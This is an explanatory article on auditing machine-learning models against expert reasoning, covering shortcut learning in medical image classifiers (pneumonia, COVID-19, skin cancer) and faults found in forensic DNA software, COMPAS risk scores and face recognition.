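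When a model uses the scanner as a shortcut, the missing cases are fairly easy to produce, because a laboratory can scan the same slide on several machines. In *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive*, Carloni, Brattoli and colleagues (2025) found that large models for tissue images still gave different outputs for the same tissue on different scanners. The team reduced these differences with a contrastive loss, a training target that typically makes the activations for matching images more similar. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) also concludes that matched images are a practical resource for improving such models after their initial training. When the shortcut is a chest drain, the missing cases are harder to get, because no hospital can withhold drains from patients to balance its archive. Even balanced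 data may not be enough. When Fel and colleagues trained the same kind of model on X-rays with equal numbers of every combination, accuracy in the worst group rose from 33.3% to only 56.0%.

The remaining option is to penalise reliance on the wrong feature during training. Fel and colleagues add a term to the quantity that training minimises:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × average of ν²

The number ν measures how strongly the model's output depends on a direction v in its activations. For the drain, v is the average activation for images with a drain minus the average for images without one. The last stage of the X-ray model is a weighted sum of the activations, with weights w, so in the simplest version ν is w · v. The penalty pushes ν towards zero. The activations may still show that a drain is present, but the output depends less on it.

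Several versions of the penalty matched or exceeded the 56.0% from balanced data when their directions were derived from the features that the language model had rated. Each group had only 25 patients, so one patient changes a group's result by four percentage points. The team also chose the penalty's strength using a validation set with known drains, so the method still needed some labelled cases. In experiments where training could alter the activations themselves, information about the unwanted feature sometimes moved to a form that the penalty did not cover.

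Witte and colleagues took a blunter approach and set the scanner features to zero before training a model to predict whether prostate cancer would return. They measured the chance that the model ranks a patient who relapsed above one who did not, where 50% is guessing. On the two familiar set-ups, this rose from 68.4% to 69.6% with 256 features removed, but it was already 69.3% with the autoencoder alone, so removing the features added only 0.3 points. On four unfamiliar kinds of image, the average rose from 61.4% to 62.2%, and only after removing 3,500 of the 3,840 features. On one of the four, it fell from 60.5% to 58.6%. Differences between two scanners evidently don't cover everything that can change between laboratories.

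A repair can also leave other shortcuts in place. Fel and colleagues got better results from penalising eight directions than from penalising one, possibly because drains vary in position, or because electrodes and printed text were also correlated with the disease. A model that can no longer use the drain may start relying on the electrodes, so the developer should repeat the comparison with the expert after each repair.

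## What failures has the comparison revealed in medicine?

Researchers have compared explanations of models' decisions with medical knowledge since the 1990s, and several of these audits exposed serious faults. In some, the explanation revealed the fault before anyone had seen the model fail, early enough to protect patients. In others, researchers first saw accuracy fall at a new hospital, then used explanations to find out why. Such explanations can help researchers repair the model, but an ordinary external test had already detected the problem.

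Most of the audits measure accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a model ranks a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

### The asthma rule that stopped a trial

The pneumonia model that rated asthma as protective dates back to a large project in the mid-1990s. According to Caruana and colleagues, the project tested whether machine learning could help decide which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital and which to treat at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one set of patients, against 0.77 for logistic regression. The networks were strong candidates for the project's planned clinical trial.

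The project also tried a program that writes its model as a list of rules. This model was less accurate, but people could read it, and one of its rules assigned a lower risk of dying from pneumonia to patients with a history of asthma. The researchers recognised that asthma actually raises this risk and traced the rule to the intensive care these patients had usually received.

Nobody could read the neural networks to find the asthma rule, but the researchers inferred that the networks had learned it from the same patients. They knew how to fix that, for instance by removing asthma from the inputs, but they worried about patterns they had not thought of. For example, pregnant women with pneumonia might also receive prompt, aggressive care, so a network could have learned that they were safe to send home. The project therefore used logistic regression instead. That model had also learned that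 asthma was protective, but the researchers could correct this by changing one visible weight.

The explanation revealed the fault before any patient was at risk, although it came from a different model than the one rejected because of it.

Caruana and colleagues later returned to one of the project's datasets to see how accurate a readable model could be. They trained several models on 9,847 patients and tested them on another 4,352. Logistic regression scored 0.843, and two methods that combine many decision trees scored 0.846 and 0.849. The readable model, an additive one, scored 0.854, and 0.857 when it included ten pairs of inputs. The old neural network had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on these patients, so the readable model roughly matched the network.

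The model's curves revealed other patterns that looked wrong. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both lowered the predicted risk, and the researchers suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier or more aggressive care. The model also treated a zero on a kidney function test as a sign of low risk. The records contained a zero if nobody had measured the value, and the model presumably linked zeros to low risk because doctors tend not to order the test for patients who look well. Like the imagined sepsis model that relied on order slips, it had learned the doctors' ordering habits.

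An external test of accuracy would probably not have exposed the asthma rule, because asthma patients do well wherever doctors rush them to intensive care, and the rule predicts correctly there. It becomes dangerous when someone uses it to withhold that care. In slides for a talk, Caruana (2022) describes the original model as good for health insurers but in need of repair before anyone uses it to choose treatment. The model predicts what will happen under normal care, which is what an insurer wants to know, but a doctor has to decide what that care should be.

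### A pneumonia detector that recognised the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, trained neural networks to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays. They had 158,323 images from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a hospital network in Indiana. The labels marked pneumonia in 34.2% of Mount Sinai's images, compared with 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. Many of Mount Sinai's patients were too unstable to travel to the radiology department. The software that labelled its images also counted an image as pneumonia whenever a radiologist mentioned it as a possibility.

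A network trained on NIH and Mount Sinai images scored 0.931 on new patients from those two institutions and 0.815 in Indiana. But the first figure is misleading, because a model can score well on the combined test simply by recognising the hospital. If the test patients resemble the full archives, then in about 73% of all possible pairs of a patient with pneumonia and a patient without it, the first is from Mount Sinai and the second from NIH. A rule that always ranks Mount Sinai above NIH gets all of these pairs right. It has to guess when both patients come from the same hospital, which accounts for another 25%, and it gets the remaining 2% wrong:

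AUC ≈ 0.73 + ½ × 0.25 ≈ 0.86

Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for a rule that used only each hospital's pneumonia rate. Their network scored 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within NIH, where recognising the source of an X-ray could not help. Its result in Indiana was therefore about as good as its best result without that help. A hospital that bought the network because of the 0.931 would still have been badly misled.

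To test whether the source was visible in the images, the researchers trained another network to name the hospital. It was right for more than 99.9% of the test images from NIH and Mount Sinai and for 95.6% of those from Indiana. They also divided each image in a sample from NIH into 49 squares. On average, the network could identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty from any one of about 36 squares. The corners, where technicians place a metal token to mark the patient's left or right side, gave particularly strong clues, though the token has nothing to do with pneumonia.

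The same problem existed within Mount Sinai. A network distinguished portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with no errors in 6,254 images, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the system stored the emergency images with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images.

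These results show what a network can detect, but not that the pneumonia network used it. Better evidence came from an experiment in which the researchers built five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. The overall pneumonia rate was always 5%, but they varied how the cases were divided between the hospitals:

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC on new patients from the same mix | AUC in Indiana |
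| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When a patient's hospital was a stronger predictor of the diagnosis, the network did better on patients from the same mix of hospitals and worse on patients from Indiana. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so each score there is rough, but the pattern was the same whichever hospital had the higher pneumonia rate.

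Zech and colleagues found the fall in accuracy by comparing hospitals, and then looked for an explanation by investigating whether networks could detect which hospital an image came from. They did not ask radiologists for reasons to compare with the networks', though a non-specialist can see that a metal token is not a symptom.

*An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020) tested a suspected shortcut, the view position, which is whether the X-ray beam passed through the patient from front to back or from back to front. Staff usually X-ray bedridden patients from the front, so the view is a clue to how ill someone is. The researchers trained a pneumonia model to ignore the view, and it did better at outside hospitals than a model with standard training. If the view had been a reliable sign of pneumonia everywhere, ignoring it should have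 made the model worse.

### COVID-19 detectors that relied on markers and arrows

Researchers built thousands of AI systems in 2020 to identify COVID-19 in chest images, according to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*. Many of the X-ray models were trained on positive images from one source and negative images from another. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020; final version in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2021) describes a typical combination. The 408 positive images came from a public collection of images taken from figures in scientific articles and other online sources, and the 112,120 negative images came from the NIH. Any systematic difference between the two sources therefore predicted the diagnosis perfectly.

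Developers had mostly published instructions for building their models and not the trained models themselves, so the team followed the instructions and built its own versions. It also assembled a second dataset in which the positive and negative images both came from the Valencia region of Spain. DeGrave gives the scores:

| Training data | AUC on new images from the same sources | AUC on the other dataset |
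| --- | --- | --- |
| Online collection and NIH | 0.992 | 0.76 |
| Valencia region | 0.995 | 0.70 |

Guessing scores 0.5, so the first model lost about half of its advantage over guessing. Nine other network designs showed a similar fall. The published figures were more likely to show visible disease, so the team checked whether the two datasets defined COVID-19 differently. It relabelled the Spanish images, counting a case as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, but the gap remained.

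The team looked for reasons only after seeing this drop. Its saliency maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted left–right markers, arrows drawn on published images, the edges of the picture, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart. Radiologists do not routinely use these regions to assess COVID-19, according to the medical literature the team consulted. An image generator that made negative X-rays look positive also changed the markers and borders. It changed the cloudiness of the lungs too, which suggests that networks can learn real signs of the disease from such data.

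The researchers then swapped the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. The negative image's predicted probability of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to almost 50% (log-odds of −13.86 to −0.01). The positive image's probability fell less, from above 99.99% to about 98.8%. For comparison, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size in each image, and at most four of them had a larger effect than the marker. Further swaps in a random sample of X-rays confirmed that the models relied on the markers across the dataset.

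Here too, the explanation accounted for a drop in performance that the external test had already revealed. But the audit also suggested that the external score itself could be too high. In both datasets, a larger share of men than women had COVID-19, and patients with the disease were positioned differently for the X-ray from those without it. A model could use these differences at both hospitals, which would raise its score on the external test. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that only a minority of their models' performance came from genuine signs of COVID-19. This conclusion is partly an inference, because they showed that the same type of network could learn to recognise a patient's sex from an X-ray, but not that the COVID-19 models used this information.

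Attempts to fix the models gave some support to the team's account. Cropping the images to the central 75%, which removed the text markers, did not improve the external score. DeGrave thinks the models probably switched to other shortcuts. Another attempt used a new training set whose positive and negative images came from the same hospitals over the same period, which left less difference between the sources for the models to exploit. The external score rose from 0.70 to 0.80, even though the new set had only about a twentieth as many images as the earlier Spanish set.

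Several developers had already checked their COVID-19 models with saliency maps and reported no problem, but each had published maps for only one to three X-rays. COVID-Net's developers found no sign of shortcuts in the three images they presented, yet when DeGrave's team trained a model of the same design, its accuracy fell sharply on outside data. A few maps may highlight the lungs even though the model relies on the markers in hundreds of other images. DeGrave recommends examining a large sample, which he admits takes a lot of work.

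Some shortcuts, such as a slight blur across the whole X-ray, would be hard to spot however many maps one examined. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each detect one kind of difference between positive and negative images. They detected differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, an early public dataset assembled by computer scientists, but neither difference in three datasets that medical professionals had curated.

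### Five skin cancer classifiers and two dermatologists

The counterfactual images of moles that two dermatologists described for DeGrave came from an audit of five skin cancer classifiers. DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, reported it as a preprint in May 2023. The journal *Nature Biomedical Engineering* published the final version that December as *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI* (2023). The five were:

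- DeepDerm, a reproduction of an academic model whose developers had claimed "dermatologist-level" performance;
- ModelDerm, an academic model from 2018, a later version of which gained approval for sale in Europe;
- Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection (SSCD), two smartphone apps for consumers;
- SIIM-ISIC, which imitates the winner of a 2020 competition.

The developers of some other prominent models declined to share them.

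The team first used three sets of images to measure how well the five classifiers distinguished melanoma from harmless growths that resemble it. One set, which included a range of skin tones and some rare diseases, had supplied no training data to the classifiers. None of them performed satisfactorily on that set, so there was good reason to doubt them before anybody looked at a counterfactual image.

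For the audit itself the team used 20,260 dermoscopic images, which doctors take through a magnifying instrument, and 889 clinical images from ordinary cameras. The features that the dermatologists noticed included:

| Feature | Effect on the classifiers | Use by dermatologists |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Darker mole | Towards malignant, except for ModelDerm on dermoscopic images | Suspicious |
| More colours in the mole | Usually towards malignant | Suspicious |
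| Irregular network of pigment | Influenced DeepDerm, Scanoma and SSCD on dermoscopic images | Suspicious |
| Blue-white veil over the mole | Usually towards malignant, most prominently for SIIM-ISIC | A specific sign of melanoma |
| Darker surrounding skin | Towards malignant on clinical images | Not an established sign |
| Hair on the surrounding skin | Usually towards benign on dermoscopic images, sometimes towards malignant on clinical ones | Not an established sign |
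| Pink tint in the surrounding skin | Towards benign or malignant, depending on the classifier | Not an established sign |

The classifiers had more in common with dermatologists than the COVID-19 models had with radiologists. For every classifier, the most frequent difference between paired images was the darkness of the mole, which differed in most pairs. The more worrying features were mostly in the skin around the mole. Roxana Daneshjou, a member of the team, told Stanford's institute for human-centred AI that one classifier had wrongly associated hairiness with the likelihood of melanoma. She said that an audit gives developers the chance to correct such a problem.

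ModelDerm treated a darker mole as a sign that the mole was benign. Dermatologists also consider how dark a mole is, but they would not normally find a darker one reassuring. In one case, ModelDerm rated a melanoma as benign, and the generated version of the image that it rated malignant had a lighter mole, more redness and less hair. ModelDerm had trained only on clinical images and had the lowest accuracy of the five models on dermoscopic images, though some of the others may have had an advantage because they had trained on the same images.

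Scanoma's ratings matched the dermatologists' choices best on both types of image, but other classifiers were more accurate. Scanoma rated one harmless growth as malignant because the growth was dark and had an irregular pigment network. The dermatologists on the team found it worrying for the same reasons and would have ordered a biopsy. Experts' reasoning can fail too, so comparing a model's reasoning with theirs will not reveal every case the model gets wrong.

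Earlier research had shown that dermatology models do worse on darker skin, and the audit suggested how this might happen. All five classifiers were sensitive to darker surrounding skin in clinical images, and SIIM-ISIC, whose training images showed only light skin, was the most affected. But the generated images could not separate skin tone from poor lighting or camera settings, and in some the darker area was only a shadow or a rim around the mole. Cameras often reproduce dark skin less accurately, so a classifier that reacts to lighting could still treat patients unequally.

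The main follow-up test shifted the colour of the images. Making an image pinker made DeepDerm's output more benign and Scanoma's more malignant. The largest change was a fall of 0.17 in DeepDerm's output, on a scale from 0 to 1. If a clinic treated anything above 0.5 as suspicious, a fall of that size would move a mole's rating from 0.6 to 0.43, and the clinic would not examine it further. The team could not test most of the other features this way, because there was no reliable way to add, say, an irregular pigment network without changing anything else.

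DeGrave and colleagues predict that ordinary changes in lighting or colour balance will alter the classifiers' performance. The colour test makes this likely, but it measured how the classifiers' output changed on altered images, not errors on photographs from a new clinic. The audit suggested reasons for a weakness on dark skin that researchers already knew about, and it identified a sensitivity to colour that the accuracy scores had not shown.

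Researchers found another fault in a skin cancer system without using an explanation method. DeGrave describes a study that compared the output of software approved for sale in Europe before and after someone marked the patient's skin with gentian violet, a surgical ink. The ink affected the result. The test is simple and convincing, but somebody had to suspect the ink first. By contrast, the counterfactual images led the dermatologists to features that nobody on the team had listed in advance.

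### Recent audits and large image models

Generated images have since become a more common tool for audits. *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (Lang and Cole-Lewis, 2024) presents a Google framework that also asks reviewers from several disciplines to interpret the visual cues behind a model's predictions. A range of reviewers could help with a cue like the ward X-rays at Mount Sinai, which a radiologist might dismiss as a technical detail but someone who knows how the hospital allocates its machines could explain.

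Such images have to look real for specialists to interpret them. *Development and validation of an AI algorithm to generate realistic and meaningful* tested whether generated pictures of the retina do. Eye specialists could hardly tell them from real ones and judged that they contained clinically meaningful information. The study tested the method rather than auditing a model in use, and a realistic image isn't necessarily a faithful explanation.

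The comparison is also limited when experts cannot do a task themselves, because they then have no reasons of their own to compare with the model's. According to DeGrave, models can predict a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, which eye doctors find difficult. A follow-up study looked for the visual features involved, but those it found could explain only part of the models' performance. Models can also predict patients' race from X-rays and other scans, and investigators found no clear basis for those predictions.

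Some recent studies of large medical image models started from a fault that was already measurable. Carloni and colleagues compared pathology models across scanners, a direct test that needed no explanation of the models' decisions. The 2026 study of MedGemma looked for the cause of known changes in the model's answers. Both kinds of work can help developers repair a model, but in neither case was an explanation the first sign of the fault.

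Fel and colleagues' 2026 experiment with chest drains came closer to providing a warning, because a reviewer could have predicted the failure from the list of suspicious features alone. But the researchers had planted the shortcut themselves and knew what to look for. The experiment therefore shows that such a warning is possible, though not how often one would occur in practice.

Researchers can also look for problems in the data before training a model. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, from 2025, describes AutoQC, a free tool that examines large collections of X-rays and selects some for a person to check. A review a year into the pandemic found a lack of clinically viable COVID-19 imaging models, and the paper names shortcut learning as a major reason. Such a check might well have caught datasets whose positive and negative images looked systematically different,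 but it would not have caught the asthma rule, because there was nothing wrong with the pneumonia records.

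## What has inspection revealed about models used in policing and the courts?

Researchers have inspected far fewer models in policing than in medicine, partly because it is harder to check whether the models' outputs are correct. The teams that audited pneumonia detectors had a label for every X-ray. When a model's output is used as evidence in court, the verdict is a poor check on it, because the output may have influenced the verdict. Predictions of future crime are even harder to check, because some crimes lead to no arrest, some arrests follow no crime, and no one can observe whether a prisoner held because of a high score would have offended if released. Companies also treat most of these systems as trade secrets, and an expert who reads the code under a court order usually cannot publish what she finds.

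DNA software is the best-documented case, because a laboratory can mix DNA from known people and check the program's answers against the mixture's actual contents. Most of these programs also use a statistical model written by people, so an expert can find faults by reading the code.

### How a DNA program arrives at its number

A forensic laboratory measures DNA at a limited number of places, called loci, where people tend to differ. Each person has two variants, or alleles, at a locus, and each allele appears as a peak on a chart. Five real peaks at one locus therefore mean that at least three people contributed to the sample. When a sample contains only a few cells, an allele may fail to appear (drop-out), or a stray fragment may add a peak (drop-in). As a result, many combinations of people could have produced the same chart.

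The program weighs these combinations to calculate a likelihood ratio, the kind of figure that prosecutors used against Corey Pickett. A ratio above 1 supports the claim that the suspect, rather than a stranger, contributed DNA, and a ratio below 1 counts against it. The program calculates a ratio for each locus and multiplies them. For example, if three loci give ratios of 10, 20 and 5, the combined ratio is 1,000. If a fourth locus fits the suspect badly and gives 0.001, the combined ratio falls to 1, which favours neither side.

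There is no reference value for checking a likelihood ratio. *DNA Mixture Interpretation* (Butler, Iyer and colleagues, 2024), a review for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes one chart that gave a ratio of 4,143 when the victim's DNA was assumed to be present, and a ratio of 8 when the alternative to the suspect was his untested brother. Both can be correct because they are answers to different questions.

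Researchers can still check many ratios together. Write H₁ for "the suspect contributed", H₂ for "a stranger did" and E for the data. Among people who did not contribute, the average ratio from a correct model is:

Σ P(E | H₂) × [P(E | H₁) ÷ P(E | H₂)] = Σ P(E | H₁) = 1

The sum runs over every possible E. Because the ratios for non-contributors average one and are never negative, at most one non-contributor in 1,000 can be expected to score 1,000 or more. A program that gives such scores more often overstates its evidence. Larger ratios are harder to check. Testing a ratio of a billion takes either more than a billion comparisons or a statistical shortcut, according to a 2024 article that Butler and colleagues quote.

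### The hidden function in New York's software

New York City's Office of Chief Medical Examiner developed a program called the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST) and used it in about 1,350 criminal investigations between 2011 and 2017. For years it refused to let defence experts see the code. Some defence lawyers ran a reconstruction of the program on the office's own test data. According to CSAFE, a research centre for forensic statistics, the two programs often agreed, but the lawyers could not work out why they sometimes differed. In 2016, in *United States v. Johnson*, a federal judge ordered the office to hand over the code. Nathaniel Adams, who later supported Pickett's request, reviewed it.

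He found an undisclosed function that added up how common the observed alleles at each locus were in the population. If the total reached 97% in any of four population groups, the function dropped that locus from the calculation. It seems to have been a quick fix for errors in the data that sometimes produced impossible totals above 100%. The office had added it in 2011, after the state's forensic science commission approved the program, without telling the commission. As the invented case shows, dropping one locus can turn a ratio of 1 into a ratio of 1,000. A defendant would not have known, because the report to the court did not mention it.

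After the judge made the code public, Matthews, Babaeianjelodar and colleagues (2019), in *The Right To Confront Your Accusers*, ran the program with the function on and off. It dropped data in 104 of the 439 mixtures from the office's validation study. They then compared 40 of the affected mixtures with 700 people who had not contributed to them, which made 28,000 comparisons:

| Result for a non-contributor | Function off | Function on |
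| --- | --- | --- |
| Ratio above one (false inclusion) | 23 | 23 |
| "Moderate" support or stronger, on the office's scale | 5 | 9 |
| "Very strong" support (above 1,000) | 1 | 1 |

The paper concludes that the function skewed results towards false inclusion. Its tables support this for the strength of the ratios, but the number of false inclusions did not change, because five results became false inclusions and five stopped being false inclusions. A correct program could have given as many as 28 non-contributors a ratio of 1,000 or more, and FST gave one non-contributor such a ratio. The review therefore showed that some defendants got a different number from the one the published method would have produced, and had no way to find out, but it did not show that the program was wildly inaccurate in general. The office's wording may have mattered more to a jury. It called any ratio above 1,000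 "very strong", a label that a scale in Butler and colleagues' review reserves for ratios above one million.

Adams and two defence lawyers co-wrote the paper. Gasston, Kruijver and colleagues built a near copy of FST and studied three-person mixtures in *An examination of aspects of the probabilistic genotyping tool* (2020). Their team included developers of STRmix, the program that replaced FST in New York. On average, dropping a locus with six different alleles favoured the defendant, and dropping one with five favoured the prosecution. The samples in doubt are therefore mixtures with many alleles at the same locus, particularly those with three contributors.

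### Fifteen faults in STRmix

In December 2014, Queensland's health department raised a case that exposed a coding error in STRmix. According to STRmix (2016), the error could affect only mixtures that an analyst had treated as coming from three or four people, one of whom was known, such as the victim. The known person and the suspect together also had to account for all the clear peaks. This tended to happen when the analyst had counted one contributor too many.

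The developers estimate that the error usually changed the ratio by about a factor of ten, in either direction. South Australia's laboratory found 15 affected calculations among roughly 17,000, and all 15 moved in the defendant's favour when it repeated them. The largest change among those it reissued was from about 12.6 million to about 500,000, which is still strong evidence. New Zealand's laboratory identified seven of about 3,700 profiles for review. The statement gives no count for Queensland, where the problem was found, although STRmix's *Summary of miscodes* says that very few ratios changed outside that state.

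That summary, last updated in May 2024, lists fifteen faults that affected the reported ratio, most of them only slightly. One of the more serious faults arose in very long calculations, when a counter passed 2,147,483,647, the largest number it could hold. Most such runs failed with an error message, but a few finished and could give a real contributor a ratio below one. The developers had fixed this in one series of the program and then accidentally undone the fix. They say an analyst who reviewed the program's diagnostic figures should have noticed the problem.

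This is the developers' own account, and few outsiders can add to it. Adams has also inspected STRmix's code, but under protective orders in federal cases, as Adams and Matthews (2021) mention in a court declaration. Users noticed the first two faults without reading the code. One laboratory had repeated calculations by hand, and the other had a case that looked wrong.

### Two programs and one fingernail

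In 2016 Nick Hillary stood trial in New York State for the murder of 12-year-old Garrett Phillips. A sample from the boy's fingernail seemed to contain his own DNA and perhaps a trace of someone else's. John Buckleton, one of STRmix's developers, analysed it for the prosecution and reported support for the view that some of the DNA was Hillary's. TrueAllele, the program later used against Pickett, found no such support.

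Cybergenetics, which sells the competing program TrueAllele, blamed STRmix. Its *Hillary acquitted of Potsdam murder by New York judge* (2016) says that STRmix pointed to Hillary only when someone selected part of the data, and that the full data excluded him. STRmix's *the People of the State of New York versus Oral Nicholas Hillary* emphasises that the court found STRmix's method generally accepted. The judge nevertheless excluded the result because the police laboratory that had processed the sample had not validated STRmix on its own equipment. He later acquitted Hillary. The ruling left open which program was right, but it cast doubt on results from faint traces of a possible second person, and on using a program with a laboratory's data before anyone has tested the two together.

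A later federal case produced a similar disagreement. *Uncertainty in probabilistic genotyping of low template DNA*, by William Thompson (2023), compares the two programs' results on one very small sample. Both results favoured the defendant, but the ratio was 24 from STRmix and more than a million from TrueAllele.

Butler and colleagues describe a larger comparison of STRmix and TrueAllele, with 48 laboratory-made mixtures and 152 pairs of results. The two programs' ratios were within a factor of 100 of each other in 52% of the pairs and differed by a factor of 10,000 or more in 26%. Many of the differences would not have changed a conclusion, but 9% might have. In the worst case, a four-person mixture with a degraded minor contributor, STRmix gave that person a ratio above one million, while TrueAllele's ratio was below one in ten million. The programs differ in how they treat missing alleles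 and the small false peaks that the copying process creates beside real ones. Both differences matter most when there is little DNA.

### Samples outside the tested range

The NIST review describes this kind of software as the best available tool for mixtures, but does not call it reliable or unreliable in general, because a program that does well on fresh blood from two people may do badly on DNA from a door handle that four people have touched. An expert judging a result in court needs tests on known samples of similar complexity. A laboratory may limit its use of the software to samples with at most four contributors, for example, or with a minimum quantity of DNA. New York's office validated FST for two- and three-person mixtures but not for four-person mixtures.

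Outsiders usually cannot check whether a sample falls inside the tested range. Butler and colleagues found that public validation data lacked the detail needed for an independent assessment. Some laboratories offered to show NIST their studies privately, but the reviewers refused because people would then be trusting NIST instead of the laboratory. Routine tests of analysts' skill don't provide the missing data either, since they mostly use DNA from one person or simple two-person mixtures with plenty of DNA.

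Even a correct likelihood ratio doesn't show how the DNA got onto an object, and neither does inspecting the code. A suspect's DNA could reach a gun, for example, if the suspect shook hands with someone who then held it. For its FST study, the New York office cleaned some objects with bleach and alcohol before volunteers handled them, but some samples still contained DNA from other people.

### COMPAS, age and a three-line rule

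COMPAS, the program whose scores helped send Eric Loomis to prison, has had no public code review, so researchers have had to infer how it works from its scores. Most use records from Broward County, Florida, which the news organisation ProPublica obtained for an investigation in 2016. Matthews and colleagues recount that ProPublica found COMPAS was more likely to wrongly label Black defendants than white defendants as future criminals, and more likely to wrongly label white defendants as low-risk.

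In *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) tried to reconstruct part of COMPAS. They looked at the lowest scores that defendants of each age received, reasoning that these people had little else to raise their score. These lowest scores did not fall in a straight line with age, although the company's description of the model had implied they would. They then subtracted the estimated effect of age and examined what was left. They concluded that COMPAS does not necessarily depend on race except through age and criminal history, and that ProPublica reached a different answer because it made a wrong assumption about age.

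This does not make the scores fair, because arrest records can reflect where police patrol. Secrecy weakened the arguments of the model's critics as well as its defenders, because for four years people relied on a guess about its form. The researchers also found many defendants with long criminal histories and low scores, and suspected errors in the data. A judge who saw such a mismatch could check the file before relying on the score.

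Readable rules do about as well. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, had a computer search for the best short list of rules on the Florida data. It predicts an arrest within two years if the defendant is:

- a man aged 18 to 20;
- aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences; or
- anyone with more than three prior offences.

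The short rule list, which predicts no arrest for anyone its rules don't cover, was about as accurate as COMPAS. *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (Dressel and Farid, 2018) reports that a formula using only age and the number of previous convictions was 66.8% accurate, compared with 65.4% for COMPAS. About 45% of these defendants were arrested again, so a rule that always predicted "no" would have been right about 55% of the time. The list, the formula and COMPAS don't predict one person's future very well, but a defendant can check the list against his own record in a minute.

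In 2018 the vendor, by then called Equivant, replied to Dressel and Farid that their result confirmed COMPAS's accuracy. It said that the risk score uses six inputs and that most of the questionnaire's 137 items assess a person's needs. *Setting the Record Straight* (2020), by Equivant employees Jackson and Mendoza, also disputed Rudin and colleagues' description of the product. If six inputs are enough, complexity would not stop a defendant from understanding their weights, so the case for keeping them secret is commercial.

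### Face recognition and trained examiners

In face recognition, researchers have mostly compared the errors of software and experts rather than their reasons. Phillips, Yates and colleagues (2018), in *Face Recognition Accuracy of Forensic Examiners, Superrecognizers, and Face Recognition Algorithms*, chose 20 difficult pairs of photographs and tested people and algorithms on whether each pair showed the same person. They measured accuracy by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), where guessing gives 0.5.

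| Who or what compared the faces | Median AUC for people, AUC for software |
| --- | --- |
| Forensic face examiners | 0.93 |
| Reviewers trained to make quicker comparisons | 0.87 |
| People with exceptional natural ability | 0.83 |
| Fingerprint examiners | 0.76 |
| Students | 0.68 |
| Software from 2015 | 0.68 |
| Best software from 2017 | 0.96 |

Combining one examiner's ratings with the best program's gave better results than combining two examiners' ratings. The examiner and the program evidently made different mistakes, so combining their ratings could correct some of them. But the test used only 20 pairs of faces, and a police search is a harder task. The search picks the most similar faces from a database that may hold millions and may not include the culprit, so an innocent person at the top of the list is likely to look very much like the culprit.

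Image quality explains some of the errors. *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images* (Cuellar, To and Mehrotra, 2025) altered the contrast, brightness, sharpness, pose and resolution of artificial faces and ran searches with one openly available system. The system missed more true matches when images were blurred or low in resolution. But false matches were most common when image quality was close to the original, so a clear photograph does not protect an innocent person from being falsely matched. Errors were more frequent for women and for Black people, and most frequent for Black women. Artificial faces allow a controlled experiment, but the error rates may differ for real faces.

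Lighting can also create a false match. In *Face Recognition Accuracy Across Demographics*, Wu, Albiero and colleagues (2023) found that photographs of two different people were more likely to match if both were underexposed or both were overexposed. That resembles a shortcut, and it suggests that dim footage will produce more false matches against dim custody photographs, a prediction a police force could test. Cameras set for light skin tend to underexpose dark skin, which would account for part of the racial gap.

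Britain's National Physical Laboratory measured a racial gap in the errors of the software that UK police use to search custody photographs. Results published in December 2025 showed that, at one setting, searches wrongly returned a match for 0.04% of white subjects, 4.0% of Asian subjects and 5.5% of Black subjects, including 9.9% of Black women. The laboratory found the gap by comparing error rates between groups, without needing an explanation of any match. An overall error rate could hide the gap, and that is roughly what a maker might publish to satisfy the New Jersey Supreme Court's 2026 ruling in *Miles*.

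### Training on the regions people look at

In *Human-Aided Saliency Maps Improve Generalization of Deep Learning*, Boyd, Bowyer and Czajka (2022) tried to prevent such failures in a related task, detecting fake irises, by building human judgement into training. They asked people to mark the parts of iris images that had helped them tell a real eye from a fake, such as a printed picture or a patterned contact lens, and then blurred the unmarked parts of the training images. On data from a 2020 competition, the resulting model had an error of 16.37%, compared with 29.78% for the competition's winner.

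Their later method, CYBORG, leaves the images alone and changes the quantity that training minimises:

total loss = α × classification loss + (1 − α) × difference between the human's map and the network's map

The network's map is a saliency map, recalculated during training, and α sets the balance between the two parts. In *CYBORG: Blending Human Saliency Into the Loss Improves Deep Learning*, Boyd, Tinsley and colleagues (2023) trained networks this way to distinguish photographs of faces from computer-generated ones. They report better accuracy on new images from six face generators. Ordinary training did not match that accuracy even with seven times as many images.

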